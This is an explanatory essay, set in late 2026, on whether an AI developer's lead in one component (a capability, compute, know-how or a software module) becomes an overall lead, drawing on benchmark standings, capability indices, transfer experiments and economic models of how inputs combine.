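# Does a lead in one part of AI become an overall lead? Components, infrastructure, money and organisation

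## What does it mean to lead in AI?

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026). Which of them is ahead depends on the measure. A company can have the best model for writing software, the largest data centre or the most money without having the best AI overall. A *lead* is the margin by which one developer is ahead. An *overall lead* is a lead in overall AI capability, and the *frontrunner* is the developer that holds it at a given time.

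SpaceXAI in the autumn of 2026 is a good example of a company with a lead in infrastructure but not in models. It owns the chips in Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which cost an estimated $35.8 billion according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, in this case largely from satellite images. A report of 6 November 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, describes the site as the largest AI data centre in the world by computing capacity. Four days later Elon Musk, who controls the company, was asked on X how its coming model, Grok 4.8, compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He replied "Not as good," according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Musk gave no test scores, but a developer has little reason to understate its own product, so the admission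 deserves some weight. Anthropic, itself one of the users of Colossus 2, already had a newer model than Opus 5.5 by then.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available at the time. Making one starts with *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines a common unit, the H100-equivalent, as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The Colossus 2 data center comes to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Peak performance is a maximum, and how close a training run gets to it depends on how well engineers keep the chips supplied with data.

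Pretraining has usually been the longest stretch of computation. The model is a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program changes them little by little until the network predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing and code. The choice of text matters a good deal. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which released Grok 4.5 in June 2026, says it filtered the model's training data heavily, removed duplicates and selected material by subject. The training ran on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips.

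A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions and good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. Grok 4.5 trained on hundreds of thousands of such tasks, mostly from software engineering, with automatic grading. Some attempts lasted many hours, so SpaceXAI had to build its system to continue training while they ran. When Musk made his comparison, Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining but was still in reinforcement learning, and he called it "not yet incredible".

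The finished model runs inside ordinary software, often called a harness, which gives it files, tools and a command line and returns the results of its actions. Anthropic's harness for programming is Claude Code, OpenAI's is Codex and SpaceXAI's is Grok Build. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ran Grok 4.5 inside Grok Build to score it on coding work, so the resulting 76 points measure the model and harness together.

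The last part is inference, or serving the model to customers, where cost matters as much as quality. In the same tests, The Decoder reports, Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code scored one point higher than SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build but cost $11.80 a task against $2.49. Part of the difference is the price of each token (the fragment of text by which developers bill), and part is that Grok used 1.9 million tokens for a task where Fable used 7.2 million.

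### Three meanings of "component"

People who ask whether a lead in one component becomes an overall lead may mean any of three things, and the answer depends on which.

A component can be a capability, something the model does well. Grok 4.5 nearly matched Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex command-line work, scoring 83.3% to Fable 5's 84.3%. But it scored 53% to Fable 5's 70% on DeepSWE 1.1, where the model must resolve real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. Getting better at command-line work does not by itself improve a model's other skills. Two skills improve together when something they both depend on, such as pretraining, gets better, and they diverge when a developer trains for one in particular. Whether the best model at one task is also the best at others therefore depends on how closely scores on those tasks correlate.

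A component can also be a production input, such as chips, electricity, data, the time of good researchers, or a data centre like Colossus 2. The economic questions about an input are how much its owner can get out of it, given everything else the owner has, and whether rivals can buy the same thing. A developer can let others use its model's mathematical ability without making the model worse at mathematics, but when it leases out a data centre, its chips train or run another company's models instead of its own. The owner and user of a data centre differ often enough that Epoch AI records them in separate columns. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, and Anthropic uses it.

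In the remaining sense, a component is a module, a piece of the AI system that engineers could replace. The harness and the software that runs the model for customers are both modules. Musk said in November that SpaceXAI had replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used software packages, with its own code in C and C++ for reinforcement learning and inference. As IBTimes UK points out, such a rewrite does not automatically make the model's answers more accurate or even faster. If it does make them faster, every model that SpaceXAI serves becomes cheaper to run, but the quality of the answers stays the same. How much a superior module improves the whole system depends on whether the old module was limiting the system's performance, which is an engineering question.

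Some components fall into different categories depending on how they are used. A model's programming skill is a capability when a customer pays for it, and a production input when the developer uses it to write the code that trains the next model. Much of the disagreement about whether a lead in coding matters more than other leads comes from this double role.

### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

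A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It measures performance only on those tasks, and once the best models get nearly all of them right, it no longer shows which model is better (researchers call such a benchmark saturated). Scores also depend on the test conditions. In Anthropic's published results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, but Opus 5.5 was run at a higher setting for how long the model may reason before it answers.

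The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to get past the narrowness and the saturation. It is a single score per model, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. No model has taken all the tests, and the oldest and newest models may have none in common, so the method relies on overlaps: if some models took both test A and test B, their results show which is harder, and that in turn allows a comparison between models that took only one of the two. Epoch AI fits the following curve to all the results at once:

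expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.5, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50% and one with an ECI of 155 should score 92%. If the slope were 0.1, they should score 50% and 62%. The same five-point lead in ECI can therefore produce a gap of 42 percentage points on one valid benchmark and 12 on another.

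The formula uses only the difference between C and D, multiplied by α. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every α, would not change the predicted scores. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, which Epoch has set at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 at its medium setting, according to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a reworking of the index by outside analysts. Zero on this scale has no meaning, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

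Equal steps on the ECI need not be equal gains in capability either. An online essay, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, and argues that the modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores. This seems right, and it means the index is better evidence of which of two models is stronger than of how much stronger it is. Comparisons between companies are also affected by Epoch's use of each model's best score on each benchmark, which gives full credit to a model that needs a great deal of computation to reach that score. Google DeepMind, one of the developers being compared, funded the work behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, though the method assumes nothing about how capability grows with time or training compute.

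### Months, points and multiples of compute

A lead can be measured in months, score or compute. The lead in months is the time the follower will take to reach what the leader already has (the follower's *lag*). The lead in score is the gap on a benchmark or on an index such as the ECI. The lead in compute is how many times more computing power the follower would need, with its present methods, to match the leader.

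These can move in different directions. In the invented example below, a tenfold increase in compute always gains the follower ten points. Between the two years, the follower also finds better training methods. They let it get as much out of one chip as it used to get out of 3.2, but it has not yet trained a model with them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in score | 5 points | 10 points |
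| Follower's rate of improvement | 5 points a year | 15 points a year |
| Lead in months | 12 | 8 |
| Compute the follower needs to catch up | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

The lead doubled when measured in points, shrank by a third when measured in months, and stayed the same when measured in compute. A ten-point gap required ten times the compute with the old methods but requires 3.2 times with the new ones, so a gap twice as large represents about the same multiple of compute as before. One could honestly argue either that the leader was pulling away or that its lead was shrinking.

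Rankings of inputs also depend on what is measured. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity but second by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 at about 946. The two rankings can differ because some chips do more computation per watt than others. The order by power is also very uncertain, because the two estimates differ by a factor of only 1.1, and Epoch says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

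A lead measured in months depends on which model is used for comparison. Musk predicted on 10 November that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5" in two or three months. Anthropic had introduced Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so if he is right, SpaceXAI will pass that model about four months after its introduction. SpaceXAI would not necessarily have caught up with Anthropic, which introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before Musk made his prediction.

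### What outsiders cannot test

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can access, but developers keep some models private and delay the release of others. Grok 4.8 had no public scores in mid-November. Anthropic let only verified users access Mythos 5.2 for specialised cybersecurity and biomedical work. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

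Public rankings favour developers that release quickly, and can place them above developers that reached the same level earlier. Suppose one developer releases its models a month after finishing them, and another takes five months because it tests for longer. If the first developer's public models are three months ahead, the second developer reached the same level a month earlier. We expect this distortion to be worst when developers hold models back for safety reasons, since the strongest models are the most likely to be dangerous.

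### The frontrunner and its slack

The question in its present form owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the frontrunner in developing machines far more intelligent than people would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) wrote in a summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence 7*, that the leading project in past technological races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that length is decisive only if capability grows enormously during it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to the same post, thought this unlikely. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a head start still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined.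 He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

A lead too small for world domination can still matter for safety. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) considers a case where the final work on controlling an advanced system can begin only once the rest of the system exists. If that work takes six months, a developer with rivals close behind may lose its lead by doing it, and with enough rivals near the frontier, at least one will probably go ahead without it. Safety may also reduce performance, and Bostrom's example is a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A frontrunner can accept the delay or the slower system only if it has room to spare, which he calls slack.

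A pause uses up a developer's lead in time and a hundredfold slowdown uses up its lead in compute, so a developer might have enough of a lead for one but not the other. By public measures, no developer had much of a lead in time in late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, announced on 28 October, took first place on Artificial Analysis's general index with a score of 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. By the middle of November, about two weeks later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had passed it with 65. That interval is weak evidence of how long Google will need to reach 65, and the scores don't show what either company had yet to release. A developer considering a six-month pause, like everyone else, has to guess at its rivals' unreleased models.

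Bostrom saw an advantage in a closer race, which makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He also expected that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their access to compute and data.

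## Is the developer that is best at one task best at the others?

On the public tests of late 2026, the developer that was best at one task was usually not best at the others. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its general index on 27 October, six different models held first place across its nine tests. Anthropic's models led four tests, OpenAI's led two, and Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot led one each.

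A developer can come first on a well-known test and still be a long way from the overall lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the command-line test, with 67%, but it scored 46 on the index as a whole, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level exam questions, Kimi got 37% and Opus got 68%.

### The standings in autumn 2026

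Each row of the table below compares the leading model with one from a rival company on the same version of the test. Artificial Analysis ran the first four tests itself. The next three rows use figures that Anthropic published when it released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, taken from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. These figures deserve some caution because a developer chooses which of its results to publish. The last two rows come from Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported Arena's standings for the last full week of November.

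| Task | First place | A rival's score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes a maintainer would accept (FrontierCode 2.0) | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | GPT-6 Astra, 42% | Artificial Analysis, October |
| Expert exam questions (HLE-Diamond) | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | GPT-6 Astra, 64% | Artificial Analysis, October |
| Scientific work at the command line (Terminal-Bench-Science) | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Claude Opus 5.5, 59% | Artificial Analysis, October |
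| Research-level physics (CritPt v2, hard subset) | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Claude Opus 5.5, 61% | Artificial Analysis, October |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% | Anthropic, November |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, 51.4% | Anthropic, November |
| Control of a simulated two-armed robot (RoboDojo) | Claude Fable 5.2, 64.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.8% | Anthropic, November |
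| General questions | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Meta's Muse Wonder, 1512 | Arena voters, November |
| Front-end web coding | Claude Fable 5.2, 1822 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1769 | Arena voters, November |

Google's lead on business workflows is probably real, because Anthropic had no reason to favour a competitor. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also came first in October, with 78%, on Artificial Analysis's own version of AutomationBench. This doesn't show that Argon is better than Carbon, which scored 53.9%, because the two scores come from different versions of the test.

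Changing the harness can matter more than changing the model. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features and 62.7% with the standard one. The 37-point difference is larger than any gap in the table.

Some of these rankings may already be out of date. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in early September, before Opus 5.5 and then Kimi passed it. In Anthropic's November figures, its restricted model Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%. Eight days after Anthropic's release, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra, which is not included in those figures.

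The longest-lasting pattern is that OpenAI's models are relatively good at mathematics and Anthropic's at software. OpenAI would dispute the claim about software, having called GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date" when it announced the model in September. Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its capabilities index (the ECI) for the two fields. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest mathematics score on record, 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led the general index by 166 to 164 despite being behind in software engineering, the skill with the most obvious use in AI development.

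The same split shows up in older models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model with its own general score and finds that most generations score higher in software and lower in mathematics. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. OpenAI's difficulty with software seems to have continued into November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on its 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but calls it "bad at software engineering".

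On the general index the leaders are too close to rank. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave these scores in late October:

| Model | ECI |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with such scores, and for OpenAI's earlier model o3 it ran from 145.3 to 148.5. If the new scores are about as uncertain, a one-point gap means nothing and a three-point gap means little. Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in October although the model was the same, presumably because Epoch AI had more test results by then. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models took over the top of the index in November. Hong also gave six models, including those two, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none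 met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Artificial Analysis's index showed a clearer leader in November, with Fable 5.2 at 65, but that lead depends on how long the model may reason. thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 scores 62 at the next setting down, which ties it with its rivals. Arena's rankings differ from both indices, with no OpenAI model in the top ten for general questions in late November. Arena records which answers people prefer, not whether they are correct, and most of its margins are small. On the usual Elo scale, Gemini 4 Carbon's 15-point lead over Muse Wonder means voters would prefer Carbon's answer about 52% of the time. Fable 5.2's 53-point lead over Carbon in front-end coding corresponds to about 58%.

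### The general factor in benchmark scores

Different developers lead on different tests, but the tests rank models in fairly similar orders. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

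Psychologists found a similar pattern in people and called the common element *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. A model could in principle do a thousand things well without there being any general factor, if skill at one did not help predict skill at another.

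The usual way to look for such a factor is principal-component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weights that make the weighted sum of scores vary most across models. That sum is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first component accounts for a large share of the total variance and all its weights are positive, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest.

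In a simple case one can calculate the share directly. Suppose there are *n* benchmarks with equally spread scores, and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*. Then

share of the first component = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The first component accounts for 12.5% of the variance across eight unrelated benchmarks, and 76% if every pair has a correlation of 0.73. So a large first component mostly means that the benchmarks are highly correlated, and it doesn't explain why.

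*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to 77 open models from 21 families, all of them pretrained only. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the tests, the second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, even in families that specialised in code.

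In two earlier analyses that Ruan and colleagues cite, Ilić found one factor that explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards, and Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to explain 82% on another collection of tests. The number of factors evidently depends on which models and tests are analysed, as Ruan and colleagues warn.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker general factor in newer benchmarks. It covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance and again had positive weights on every benchmark. When compared with components from random data of the same size, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

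That second component is the "Claudiness" of the title. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. Anthropic made the five highest-scoring models, and OpenAI made the five lowest. The component is borderline and built partly from estimated data, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but it matches the later scores for software and mathematics and what Anthropic was known to be working on.

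### From all models to the top two

The correlations between benchmarks do not show that whoever is best on one is probably best on the others, because they come from models released years apart. In Epoch AI's comparison, the scores for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI notes, and this raises the correlations. Someone asking who leads wants to compare models released within weeks of each other.

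An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that general capability varies across all models with a standard deviation of ten points, and that each model also has its own strengths and weaknesses, which vary with a standard deviation of six points on each task. Assume bell curves for both. Scores on any two tasks then have a correlation of

10² / (10² + 6²) = 0.74

which is about what Epoch AI found. Now take two models that are 20 points apart in general capability, or nearly a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The same model will be ahead on both tasks 98% of the time. If they are one point apart, the same model will be ahead on both only 50% of the time, which is what one would expect if a coin decided each task separately.

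The real leaders look much like the second pair. In October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were one point apart on Artificial Analysis's index and level on the ECI. Each won two of the four Artificial Analysis tests in the table above. A single test score can also combine a tie and a clear win. On HLE-Diamond, both models scored 78% on the reasoning questions, and all of Opus's advantage came from the knowledge questions, where it scored 58% to Astra's 50%.

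Differences between models on a single task can also be much larger than the differences in their general scores. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that requires a long series of decisions. Mantell and Stewart report that at the hardest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its games and the company's more expensive flagship, GPT-6 Astra, won 17%, while the other models won almost none.

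The general factor is therefore good evidence of which developers are in the leading group. Someone who knows only that a model is excellent at mathematics can be fairly confident that it writes better code than a model from two years earlier, but the general factor is almost useless for choosing among the three best models in a given month.

### Does training for one skill raise the others?

The Claudiness analysis sets out two explanations for the correlations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want many skills and developers pay to train each of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a lead in one skill would spread to others by itself only in the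 deep world. In the contingent world, the developer would have to pay to build a lead in each field.

An experiment can separate the two better than a table of scores. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone and then tested it on other tasks. They used the same mathematics problems for two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's solutions that had correct final answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and training rewarded the correct ones.

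| Average score (%) | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, four tests | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Coding, one of those four | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0. The column for supervised fine-tuning shows the version whose example solutions included long reasoning.)

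Both methods taught the model mathematics. Imitation made it worse at coding and cut its score by more than half on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. Reinforcement learning improved the model in every group of tasks, including coding, which was not part of this training.

The averages for other reasoning make the transfer look larger than it probably was. The score on the planning test, one of the four, rose from 10.7% to 65.4% with reinforcement learning and to 68.6% with supervised fine-tuning. A jump that large from training on mathematics problems suggests that the original model was failing for a simple reason, perhaps the form of its answers. Without that test, the average gain on other reasoning is about 9.5 points for reinforcement learning and about one point for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics average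 by 26 points, so a little over a third of that gain carried over to the other three tests.

Huan and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference between the methods. They compared the models' internal activity and choice of words before and after training, and found that reinforcement learning changed both less than imitation did. A model that learns from its own attempts stays close to its existing behaviour, while one that imitates someone else's solutions shifts towards a different way of writing and may lose skills. They also tested more than 20 existing open-weight reasoning models, and those trained with reinforcement learning again carried more of their mathematical ability over to other work. Those models also differed in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

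The experiment used only one small model. The leading developers train on many kinds of task at once, which should protect them from the worst of the forgetting, and their larger models may generalise better. But if transfer at the frontier is similarly partial, a lead in mathematics should help a developer with coding without guaranteeing a lead there. In the experiment, a gain of 26 points in mathematics brought a gain of 11 in coding, and a rival that trained directly on code could well have gained more.

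Developers' spending also suggests that they do not expect training in one skill to produce the others. The Claudiness analysis notes heavy investment in specialised training data, including practice tasks for particular industries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company might buy such data even if skills transferred well, to gain an edge in a field with paying customers.

### Images, video, speech and robots

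The gaps between developers are wider outside text and code, partly because some developers do not compete there. Claude Fable 5.2 topped Artificial Analysis's index in November. It accepts text and images but produces only text, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so it cannot be ranked on generated images, video or speech.

Chinese developers rank higher in video than in text. IT之家 reports that two ByteDance models came sixth and seventh in Arena's video ranking for mid-November, and an Alibaba model came eighth. The highest-placed Chinese model for general questions that week was Moonshot's Kimi K3, in 20th place. Sixth place may be easier to reach in video if fewer companies make video models, so the positions are not directly comparable. The order among the Chinese companies also changes with the task. By the end of November, the highest-placed Chinese model was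 Moonshot's for general questions, Alibaba's for front-end coding and ByteDance's for generated images.

Google has the more practical result in robotics. PYMNTS reports that Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Anthropic's 64.9% on RoboDojo comes from a simulation, so comparing the two figures does not show which company is ahead.

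The RoboDojo result matters more for the question of transfer. Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6%, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks for which it had no explicit training. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the AI systems built specially to control robots. If Anthropic's account is right, this is a large gain in a field where the company does not specialise, as one would expect in a deep world. Outsiders cannot check the account, though, because they do not know what was in the training data. A high general score also does not seem to be enough to do well on RoboDojo. GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the ECI in October, but its RoboDojo score was less than half of Fable 5.2's.

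## When do strengths in separate parts multiply?

How much a strong part helps the whole depends on how the parts combine. Suppose building a good model takes only two inputs, compute and know-how (the algorithms, data recipes and engineering skill that get more capability from the same compute), and we measure both on the same scale. Developer A has strengths of 10 and 1. It might own a huge data centre but use it badly, or have excellent algorithms but very few chips. Developer B has a strength of 3 in both.

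If the parts add, overall strength is the average of the two, and A leads by 5.5 to 3. If they multiply, A has 10 × 1 = 10 and B has 3 × 3 = 9. Taking square roots puts these back on the original scale, where A leads by only 3.16 to 3. If overall strength equals that of the weaker part, A trails by 1 to 3, and would do no worse if its stronger part scored 1 instead of 10.

In AI development, strengths in separate parts can add, multiply or be limited by the weakest part. Two similar data centres roughly add, because a developer can run half of its experiments in each. Algorithms and chips come closer to multiplying, because a method that gets twice as much out of every chip gives a larger gain to a developer with more chips. Chips and electricity are close to the weakest-part case, because a chip can't run without power. Economists call inputs *substitutes* when more of one makes up for less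 of another, and *complements* when a shortage of one limits the value of the others.

### Kremer's O-ring theory

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used multiplication to explain how small differences in workers' skill could produce enormous differences in income between countries. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks, and a worker's quality q is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after the worker has done the task. A quality of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a small flaw every time that takes 5% off its value. Expected output is then

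output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is capital (machines, for instance), α is how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake.

Small differences in worker quality grow because quality is multiplied across tasks. Over ten tasks, workers with a quality of 0.95 preserve 60% of the full value, while workers with a quality of 0.90 preserve 35%. The first group is under 6% better at each task but produces 72% more. Quantity also cannot replace quality within a single product. In Kremer's examples, two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks do not add up to a good one.

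Multiplication also affects who works with whom. Suppose two firms each need two tasks done, and there are four workers, two with a quality of 0.9 and two with 0.5. If the good workers are together, total output is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.06. If each firm has one of each, it is (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.90. The firm that already has one good worker gains the most from another, so it will bid the most for one. Firms with better workers also gain more from capital, because people who make fewer mistakes waste less of the money spent renting machines.

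This suggests that in AI, good researchers and large supplies of chips will tend to end up together, even if they start in different companies. Anthropic uses data centres that SpaceXAI owns, which fits this pattern, although an owner can have other reasons to let a rival use its chips. A lead in one part could spread to the others this way even if the parts have no technical connection.

Kremer's own evidence for the theory is circumstantial. He points out that secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local branches, as they would if good secretaries worked with good bankers, but he accepts that such facts can have other causes. The model is also too strict for some AI work. The failure of the shuttle's O-rings destroyed everything else, whereas a developer whose reinforcement learning fails still has the pretrained model and can try again. It has lost only time and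 compute, though that is bad in a close race.

### The elasticity of substitution

One formula covers all three ways of combining two parts:

Y = (0.5a^r + 0.5b^r)^(1/r)

Here a and b are the strengths of the parts, Y is overall strength, and r sets how well one part can substitute for the other. When r is 1, Y is the ordinary average of a and b. As r approaches 0, Y approaches the square root of a × b, which is the multiplying case. As r falls towards minus infinity, Y approaches whichever of a and b is smaller.

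Economists usually describe the same property by the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − r). It measures how readily a producer would swap one input for another. Suppose chips become 1% more expensive relative to researchers, and a company wants to get the same results as cheaply as possible. With an elasticity of 2, it would cut its ratio of chips to researchers by about 2%, and with an elasticity of 0.5, by about 0.5%. With an elasticity of zero, it would keep the ratio the same, because the work needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions. Economists usually call inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

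| How the parts combine | r | Elasticity | A (10 and 1) | B (3 and 3) | A with its weak part raised to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 1 | Infinite | 5.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Multiplying | 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 3 | 5.48 |
| Complements | −1 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 3 | 4.62 |
| Stronger complements | −3 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Weakest part decides | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A loses its lead when the elasticity falls to about 0.93, almost as soon as the parts become complements. The further the elasticity falls below that, the less A gains from improving its strong part. At r = −1, doubling the strong part from 10 to 20 raises A's overall strength from 1.82 to 1.90, and no increase in that part could raise it past 2. Doubling the weak part from 1 to 2 would raise A's overall strength to 3.33 and put A ahead of B.

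The last column shows the result if A can buy or hire enough to reach 3 in its weak part. A then leads again at r = −1, by 4.62 to 3, and ties with B even when the weakest part determines the result. B's balance is therefore an advantage only while A cannot get what it lacks. If both developers can buy one of the parts, their order depends on the part they cannot buy, and a developer far ahead in that part has a good chance of an overall lead.

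The table also shows more exactly what "multiply" means. At r = −1, improving one part from 3 to 10 adds 0.32 to overall strength if the other part is 1 and 1.62 if the other part is 3, so the developer with the stronger second part gains about five times as much from the same improvement. When parts add, either developer gains 3.5.

The example assumes a common scale for the two parts, but nobody knows how much compute equals a given amount of know-how. If we counted the second part in units a fifth of the size, A would have 10 and 5, B would have 3 and 15, and A would lead by 5 to 3 in the weakest-part case, although neither company had changed. The order in the multiplying case would stay the same. We can say that a weak part is holding a developer back only if we know how much of each part the work requires. Kremer avoids the problem by measuring every task as a share of the product's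 value.

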